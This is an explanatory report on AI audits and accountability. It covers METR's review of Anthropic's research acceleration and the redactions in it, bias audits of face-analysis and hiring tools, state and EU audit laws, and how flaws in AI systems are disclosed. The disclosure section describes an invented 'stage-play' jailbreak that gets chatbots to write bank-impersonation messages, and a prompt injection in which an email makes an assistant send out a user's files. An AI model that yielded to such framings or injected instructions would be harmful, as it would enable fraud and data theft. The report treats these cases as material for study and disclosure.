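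METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

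The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score has since risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8).

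That interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

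Infobae describes further problems that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in work that is harder to judge. Progress during the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look more impressive.

Inside access clearly improved the evidence here. METR could include three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still see one sudden jump followed by ordinary progress, but that the internal models make this reading untenable. Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, so METR's headline finding was less new than some coverage implied. METR mainly contributed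 an outside judgement on newer data.

METR gave much less weight to employees' estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, if AI makes half of a project 12 times faster but the other half is spent waiting for training runs, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

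### Is AI causing the acceleration?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power Anthropic uses to train models, had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also thought other factors had probably contributed to the first acceleration in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution came from people using it as an assistant, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

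The 80% estimate is easy to misread. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that extra help, the rate would have been 1.2. AI has then made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be:

2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

The same calculation gives about 1.2 with METR's lower estimate of the overall pace (1.3) and about 2.1 with its upper estimate (3). All three figures include only the help AI has added since the comparison period. Anthropic's researchers were already using AI then, so AI's total effect is probably larger.

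This matters for judging a claim in Anthropic's risk report of 14 August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the report as saying that AI had made internal research significantly faster, but that Anthropic did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. METR's numbers are consistent with that claim being either right or wrong, because the answer depends on the 80% estimate, which METR called substantially uncertain, and on how much AI was helping before October 2025.

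### Where METR disagreed with Anthropic

METR's second publication of 5 November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covers the August report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

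Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic planned to have stronger protection against theft of its models, and closer monitoring of its own AI development, in place by then. If it recognises too late that it has reached the threshold, those protections may also be late.

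Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", though she described this as her own reading. Part of the disagreement is over which progress to count. If all progress counts, whatever its cause, then doubling the historical rate amounts to two years of progress in one. If only the part due to AI counts, METR's central estimates fall somewhat short of the threshold. The threshold is unreliable as a warning if two well-informed readers can apply it differently, and Anthropic would do well to specify the calculation before its next report.

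METR also read a private version of the August report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Nobody outside the company could have made that comparison. METR's criticism is more serious than a disagreement over a forecast because it concerns the impression Anthropic gave the public of facts it already had.

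The criticism came late, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the August report covered the period up to 15 July. METR's review, which cast doubt on a July conclusion, appeared in November, almost 12 weeks after that report. By then Anthropic had finished training two more internal models. When a company moves at the pace METR described, a careful review can be out of date by the time it is published.

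METR has disagreed with Anthropic before, with some effect. In May it published a review of the same section of Anthropic's February report, together with an updated version based on changes METR (2026) expected the company to make. METR included an appendix on the differences, so readers could see which criticisms came before the revision. Without both versions, a company could correct its report privately and leave the impression that the evaluator had agreed with it from the start.

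### What readers can still check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November publications. METR wrote that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what had been removed.

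METR had been able to give much stronger reassurance in May. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. That gave readers little reason to wonder about missing evidence, whereas in November they had to trust METR's judgement on much of the case.

The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the estimate of 1.9, its uncertainty and the other results METR considered. They can dispute METR's choice of comparison period or decide that the index is a bad measure. But Rodriguez notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so readers cannot properly judge how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

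thezvi points out that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow further progress. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Whether the acceleration will continue is the most important question for anyone planning safeguards, and readers got a tentative answer with little of the evidence behind it.

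Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

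This is a good argument for withholding a training method that competitors could copy. It is harder to judge whether it justifies every redaction, because only Anthropic and METR know what is missing. The commercial and safety reasons also both favour redaction, so an outsider cannot tell which one decided a doubtful case. The argument also gets stronger as the findings become more alarming, because Anthropic has more reason to hide the evidence when its methods for accelerating research are better.

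McCandlish also said that this study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and was separate from it. Anthropic has narrower rights to redact the embedded METR team's reports, so those reports may contain more evidence. That will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories it may redact, which isn't clear from the announcement. For example, a discovery that makes training much faster might or might not count as model architecture. METR's right to object publicly gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, since readers will at least hear about a dispute.

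METR would have had to leave even more out of its November study under OpenAI's terms with Transluce, which ban publishing results from internal-only models. METR based its main estimate partly on unreleased models, and it could not have included those results in the report.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays?

The companies select their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who work on site and, according to Transluce, can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing access to valuable secrets, but a company could also use a vague security objection to exclude a persistent critic. An evaluator could make this harder by publishing how many people the company had rejected.

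An evaluator that hopes to be invited back faces a subtler risk. If it embarrasses the company, the company can choose a friendlier evaluator next year without having to sue anyone. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August report is good evidence that METR was willing to take that risk, but it doesn't establish that a smaller organisation with fewer alternatives would do the same.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that large banks get whole teams of inspectors, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with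 its internal documents. Krell sells security services and has not seen METR's work from inside, but his concern about staffing is fair. The study of Anthropic's research used the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks and addressed only one of the company's risks.

Hiring more staff would take money, and independent evaluators have few good ways to get it. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations and relies on donations instead. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it means the amount of scrutiny depends on donors. METR does accept free model access and tokens (the units in which companies measure the use of their models) from the companies it evaluates, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew them, METR's work would become slower or more expensive, though METR would not go bankrupt.

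The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow companies to pay evaluators as long as the money does not depend on the findings. Payment fixed several years in advance, or made through a common fund that no single company controls, would protect evaluators better than a contract the company can decline to renew. Such funding would also make it easier to hire enough people. Evaluators who refuse all company money look more independent, but a handful of them may miss things that a larger, company-funded team would find.

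The number of evaluators and their level of access don't guarantee good work either. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face was in talks to become an evaluator at Anthropic, but her point holds. Readers can rely more on a test that other evaluators can repeat than on one team's impression of what it saw inside the company.

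Companies also have serious reasons for caution. Each person with access to an unreleased model is another potential target for attackers. Customers have not agreed to let a visiting researcher read their conversations. Anthropic adds that some information about its safety work could help people misuse its models, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Developers also had no settled standard to follow when they negotiated these agreements. AEF-1 gives evaluators a starting point, but not all companies have accepted it.

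These reasons justify keeping some evidence from the public for some time, but they are much weaker reasons for relying on a single evaluator. If a second organisation read the same confidential evidence, disagreed with METR about the 80% estimate and could say so, readers would learn how far the conclusion depends on one team's judgement, and Anthropic would not have to reveal any more data.

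## What have audits changed, with and without a legal duty?

METR and Transluce needed a company's agreement before they could look inside it, but the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis software in 2017 with only the access that any customer had. Their study, *Gender Shades* (2018), is old for this field but still useful because researchers later retested the same products, which shows what changed after an audit that nobody had commissioned.

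### Gender Shades

Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, all offered software that labelled a photographed face "male" or "female". Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that it worked better on some people than on others. The usual test photographs could not have revealed this, because darker-skinned people made up less than 6% of some standard sets. They therefore collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. About 45% of the people were women, and 46% had darker skin on a scale that dermatologists use.

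"Gender Shades" reported separate error rates for four groups, defined by gender and skin tone. Microsoft's software misclassified the gender of about 6% of the faces overall, but it was wrong for about 21% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

The researchers disclosed their findings much the way a security researcher discloses a vulnerability. Before making the results public, they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them, on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the private notice, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about 190 days.

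Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019) and added Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, May 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
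| Megvii (named) | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM (named) | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 0.0 |

All three named companies improved most on the group they had served worst. The set has only about 270 darker-skinned women, but the differences are too large to be plausibly explained by chance. The companies also could not simply have trained on the test pictures, because the researchers had not shared them. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions, which is good evidence that the study influenced them.

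The comparison with Amazon and Kairos doesn't show how much of the other companies' progress came from public pressure, or what would have happened if the researchers had only written to those companies privately. Nobody had run this test on Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so the two might have started out worse and improved just as quickly. Raji and Buolamwini also chose them non-randomly, picking Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study and Amazon because police forces were using its software. The figures do show that two companies outside the first study still had a serious flaw in 2018.

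Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several rivals together mattered, because once one company had fixed its product, the others would look bad if they did not fix theirs. That is plausible, and consistent with Amazon releasing an updated version after the 2019 paper named it. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest differences between groups in gender classification, the task on which outsiders had publicly audited them.

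The paper also suggests that companies may fix only the tasks and groups that an audit covers. A 2019 government study of 189 face-recognition programs supports this concern. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, the programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the program. Such errors can lead police to the wrong person, and better gender classification does not prevent them.

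Companies' own figures cannot replace a repeated test. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, so a customer who used every answer would have had the higher error rate.

Fixing a flaw can also cause new harm. To make its face recognition software more accurate, IBM built a collection of varied faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Some critics opposed any improvement to the software, because accurate face recognition can make surveillance more effective. In June 2020, during protests over racism in policing, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. *Gender Shades*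 had given campaigners strong evidence, but its effect on these decisions can't be separated from that of the protests.

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed audits by academics and others and concluded that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises their finding that audits outside universities often led to sanctions or changes, such as the British data protection regulator's 2023 fine against TikTok for misusing children's data. A regulator can demand records and impose a fine, so this case is little evidence of what a researcher with a customer account can achieve. Birhane and colleagues also warn of "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without changing much.

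### New York City's bias audits

New York City requires a similar kind of measurement for hiring software under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, an employer that uses a covered tool to screen candidates or consider staff for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

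The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool passes 30% of men and 20% of women on to an interview. The impact ratio for women is

0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

US agencies that enforce employment law have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and the number of applicants matters too. If the tool chose 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio would be 0.67, but choosing one more woman would close the gap. With 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the same ratio would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

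Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result. A low ratio may still create legal risk, because New York State amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise claims based on discriminatory effects, even when unintended. A rejected candidate could cite the published ratio in such a claim. The employer could reply that the tool measures something the job requires and that a less discriminatory method would not work.

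Some tools give candidates a score instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets hired. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.11, and the audit will not show it.

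Missing information can distort an audit's result even more. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. Suppose the tool that chose 30% of men and 20% of women had considered 100 of each, plus 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall to 20 out of 150, and the ratio of their rate to the men's would fall to 0.44. If the tool chose all 50, the women's rate would rise to 70 out of 150, well above the men's 30%.

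Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published figures. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though they accept that the missing people are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%. Readers of the original audits cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

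The data was sometimes of doubtful value. Auditors may pool records from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. If there are too few real records, auditors may use test data, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. More than half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) traces such problems to the city's rules, which let auditors decide how they access a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Auditors can also leave out particular periods if they disclose it.

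Companies still advertised the results. One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor awarded passes even when information was missing for most of the applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no fail that it had published. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team has published its data and code so that others can check the figures.

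In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, always in a comparison that involved race. Outsiders would rarely have seen such numbers before the law. It is much harder to find out what employers did about them. A company that got a bad result might have replaced the tool before publishing anything, which would be a good outcome, but a search of its website wouldn't reveal it.

### Who decides whether the law applies?

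Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. It covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives a score the same weight as an interview can therefore decide that it needs no audit, even if the score settles many close cases, and it doesn't have to tell the city.

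In a study published in 2024, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because any of them might have had no covered tool or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. They called this "null compliance". Applicants who find no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company has broken the law either.

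The few published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. Employers with lower ratios have more reason to conclude that the law does not cover them, or to give the score less weight, so the published results are not a fair sample of the tools in use.

By late 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants. Much of that software may do nothing the law covers, but the gap is so wide that the law's definition of covered tools probably excludes many that affect applicants' chances of being hired.

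### The State Comptroller's test calls

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints, and it received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an examination of the department's first two years of enforcement, up to June 2025.

The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline by calling it with complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline sent many callers to other agencies and told one to take the complaint to the employer.

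Lost calls cannot fully explain the low number of complaints. If three in four had been lost, the true total would be about four times as high, which is still small for a city of more than eight million people. Most rejected applicants probably did not know that a tool had scored them or that the law existed.

The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving issues such as the auditors' independence, data quality and where employers had posted the results. The department had access to technical experts in another city office but made little use of them.

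The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely on complaints. It agreed to ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer instructions for complainants and better reviews of audits. But according to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to examine why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The first two refusals are hard to defend, because the department relied on complaints and now knew they might not arrive. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, though their account agrees with DLA Piper's.

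Enforcement may now be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published in late November, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made decisions by algorithm an early priority. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. The department can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that has gone a year without an audit could face a large penalty.

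Connecticut has taken a different approach from New York. Its law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell candidates what a tool is for and what data it uses. The law does not require a bias audit, but a court hearing a discrimination claim may consider whether the employer tested for bias, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Employers therefore have a reason to test properly, because a careless audit would be poor evidence in court, but applicants get less information beforehand than they would under New York's approach.

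### Audits of the companies that build the models

Lawmakers have since turned to the developers of the most capable AI models. In July 2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already required large developers to be more open about safety, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to also require an independent audit of them. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in its RAISE Act, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it disappeared during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

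The EU relies partly on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Companies that sign are expected to have their models evaluated externally, but not to have the whole company audited.

| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
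|---|---|---|---|
| Who is examined | Employers and employment agencies that use covered tools | Developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue the year before | Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks |
| Against what | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, with no pass mark | The developer's own published safety framework | The risks and limits set out in the company's assessment under the code |
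| By whom | An independent auditor the employer engages | An independent third party the developer retains | Qualified independent evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The auditor must respect the developer's confidentiality requirements | The EU's AI Office, and the public in summary where necessary |
| What can follow | No duty to act on bias; fines for failing to audit, publish or notify | Up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones | The company must reduce unacceptable risks; the Commission can fine breaches of the AI Act |
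| Start | July 2023 | Law in force on 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

Illinois has avoided New York's problem with coverage by using a revenue threshold, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives as $500 million. A company would find it much harder to disguise its revenue than to describe a hiring score as one factor among several. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must have access to all the materials it needs.

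The penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the threshold, and far less for the largest ones. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so a critical audit can lead to a fine only if that office takes up the case.

The EU code lets a signatory do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are reasonable, since there are few good evaluators and not every update needs a new test. Their weakness is that the company makes the initial judgement, as it does under New York's law, although the AI Office receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

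Two California bills introduced in 2025 cover the people and organizations that audit or certify AI. SB 813, as proposed, would have the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their AI. Certification would be voluntary, but the protection would give developers a strong reason to seek it. It could also leave an injured person worse off if the certifier had been careless. AB 1405 would not require audits, but it would make AI auditors register with the state and give the public a way to report auditor misconduct.

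There is still no federal audit duty. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have the federal government license independent organisations and require the largest developers to hire one of them to audit their work. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), published in mid-November, still describes the federal act as a draft. The act would also stop states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models. If Congress passed it in that form, a developer could argue that the ban covered the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one took place.

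On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that appointed a weak auditor, or ignored a good one, would not be breaking any law.

### Do required audits become box-ticking?

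New York City's experience is good evidence that legally required audits can be ineffective. Employers published audits with missing data and random scores, and the department responsible found almost nothing wrong. But the city's law, Local Law 144, also lacked most of what made *Gender Shades* effective. Buolamwini and Gebru chose which companies to test, gave them all the same pictures and published the results side by side, and Buolamwini checked the companies again the next year. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether it needs an audit, pays the auditor and posts the result on its own website, where next year's version may replace it.

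The Comptroller's audit of the department was more than a formality. The Comptroller did not depend on the department for work. Its staff called the hotline themselves and found that it was losing complaints, which they would have missed if they had only asked whether the department had a complaints procedure. They also reviewed the same 32 companies as the department to check its conclusions. The Comptroller published the findings, and the department had to say which recommendations it accepted. Its answers are still only promises, and the tougher enforcement of 2026 may owe more to a new mayor and commissioner than to the audit.

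Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois law with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms. The EU law deals with bad findings more directly than New York's does. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will act on each recommendation or why it will not, and it must later publish the documents. The audit duty has not made the platforms' risk assessments reliable. X was subject to it, but none of its three annual risk reports before the scandal over sexualised images mentioned Grok.

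An auditor who checks companies against their own rules may also have to judge a company more harshly because it promised more. Suppose one Illinois developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, including models it uses only internally, and misses one test. A competitor promises to test only its public releases, and does so. The auditor would have to criticise the first company and clear the second, although the first has done more. This could lead developers to promise less. Because they must publish their frameworks, outsiders can at least compare the promises. A legislature could also set a minimum that every framework has to meet.

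Several improvements would cost little. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the authority collect every audit in one public place, keep the old ones, and require a standard format that includes the tool's version and the data's dates. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding and transcribing less than two years' worth of New York's audits. With a central collection, the department could have seen immediately which employers had not renewed theirs.

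## Who else learns of a report besides the company?

Anyone can read New York's bias audits, though they are hard to collect. A report about a flaw in an AI model, by contrast, usually goes to one company, which then decides who else hears of it. That may be enough if the flaw exists only in that company's model and has hurt nobody, but not if other developers' models share the flaw, the same accident could happen elsewhere, or people outside the company need to protect themselves.

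Suppose a researcher finds that Larkspur 2, the invented model that mistranslated medicine leaflets, refuses to write a message impersonating a bank but writes it when she presents the request as a scene in a stage play. She tries the same scene on five other companies' chatbots, and four of them also write the message, so the flaw is transferable. If she tells only Larkspur's developer, a fraudster can still use the other four models after Larkspur is repaired, and the banks whose customers would receive these messages won't hear about the flaw.

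### Telling the other developers

The researcher could write to all five companies herself, but she would have to fill in five forms and follow five sets of rules, some of which exclude jailbreaks. If she reported the flaw through a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement, she may need the first company's permission to tell the others.

Larkspur's developer could also pass the report on to other AI companies. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members at that time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement would cover the stage-play trick, since it is a way round a model's safeguards.

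Only Forum members are entitled to information shared this way, which excludes developers such as xAI in 2025 and small companies that have adapted a downloadable model. The exchanges are also confidential, so the researcher would not learn whether anyone had passed on her report. Confidentiality may be one reason Longpre and colleagues found so little evidence of sharing, but developers may also rarely share.

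MITRE, an American research organisation, began a similar exchange in October 2024. Companies send it accounts of attacks on their AI systems, and it passes them to other participants without naming the company. Anonymity makes companies more willing to contribute, but it stops participants from asking the affected company for details.

### A coordinator for everyone affected

The researcher could instead give her report to a coordinator. CERT/CC, a long-established centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of software flaws and has also handled jailbreaks. In April 2025 it published a note on two techniques that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It described them as low in severity on their own, but warned that an attacker could use them to get dangerous content from all the affected services.

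CERT/CC normally publishes a reported flaw 45 days after it first contacts the companies, whether or not they have fixed it. The deadline puts some pressure on a slow company, but CERT/CC cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. It also has limited staff and can decline cases.

In 2025, Longpre, Appel and their co-authors proposed a dedicated AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone who could help with the flaw, including data suppliers, developers, the sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The public would hear later, and for a sensitive flaw the center would set the waiting period and handle requests to extend it.

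Finding everyone affected would be the hardest part. Longpre and Appel point out that companies often build general-purpose models into products without telling the public, so nobody has a complete list of the businesses that would benefit from a report. A center could tell Larkspur's developer about the stage-play trick, but it might not know that a debt-advice charity had built its chatbot on Larkspur. The developer would have to forward the warning, since it knows its direct customers.

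The FLARE-AI tool sends one report to several recipients, but it keeps no copies, so it cannot follow up with a company that has not replied.

### When does an AI flaw get a CVE number?

A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a vulnerability. Security teams can search for it, check whether they use the affected product and see whether a fix exists.

EchoLeak qualified because it damaged confidentiality, which CVE covers along with integrity and availability. A fault in the software that runs a model would also qualify if it let a stranger take over the server. The stage-play trick probably would not, because the fraudster sees only the answer to their own request and the chatbot keeps working normally. Someone could argue that a jailbreak damages the model's integrity by making it do what its developer has forbidden, but few companies treat jailbreaks this way.

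The trick could fall within the rules if a stranger put the scene in an email and it made the recipient's AI assistant send out the recipient's files. That would be the same kind of vulnerability as EchoLeak.

The company often makes the first decision on whether a fault in its product gets a CVE number. The CVE programme authorises several hundred organisations to assign numbers, and many of them are software makers that number faults in their own products. A researcher can appeal against a refusal. Companies differ over whether to number faults in online services, which they can repair without customers doing anything. Microsoft announced in June 2024 that it would number critical faults of this kind, and EchoLeak got its number under that policy. Another company might have fixed the same fault without any public record.

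The system is also awkward for transferable flaws. Products that share no code generally get separate numbers, because one company can repair its product while another does nothing. Five assistants vulnerable to the same trick could therefore have five numbers, and a reader couldn't tell from the numbers that the flaw is shared. A related catalogue, CWE, lists types of weakness instead of individual cases. Since 2024 it has included an entry for software that fails to keep untrusted text from acting as instructions to a language model. An engineer can learn from this entry what to look for, but not which products have the problem.

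### What the incident databases count

Once somebody loses money to the stage-play trick, the event may enter a public database of AI incidents. Three of these are widely used.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries | An independent public-interest initiative, started in 2019 |
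| Source | Mostly press reports, which people submit and editors check | News articles that software collects and groups | Press reports and other public documents, which contributors submit and editors check |
| What gets in | An alleged harm or near miss involving an AI system | News of actual harm (an incident) or possible harm (a hazard) | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms or automation |
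| Approximate size | More than 1,000 incidents by 2025 | Many thousands of events | More than 1,000 entries |
| Main gaps | Harm that nobody writes about; delays while editors work | Mistakes in automatic sorting; events outside the news it scans | Harm that nobody writes about; a broad scope that makes totals hard to interpret |

The sizes of the three databases are not comparable because each has different rules for what it includes. The OECD's software can add an event without waiting for a volunteer, and its count covers hazards as well as harm. AIAAIC includes disputes over systems that may not have injured anyone, and some entries involve simple algorithms that the other two might leave out.

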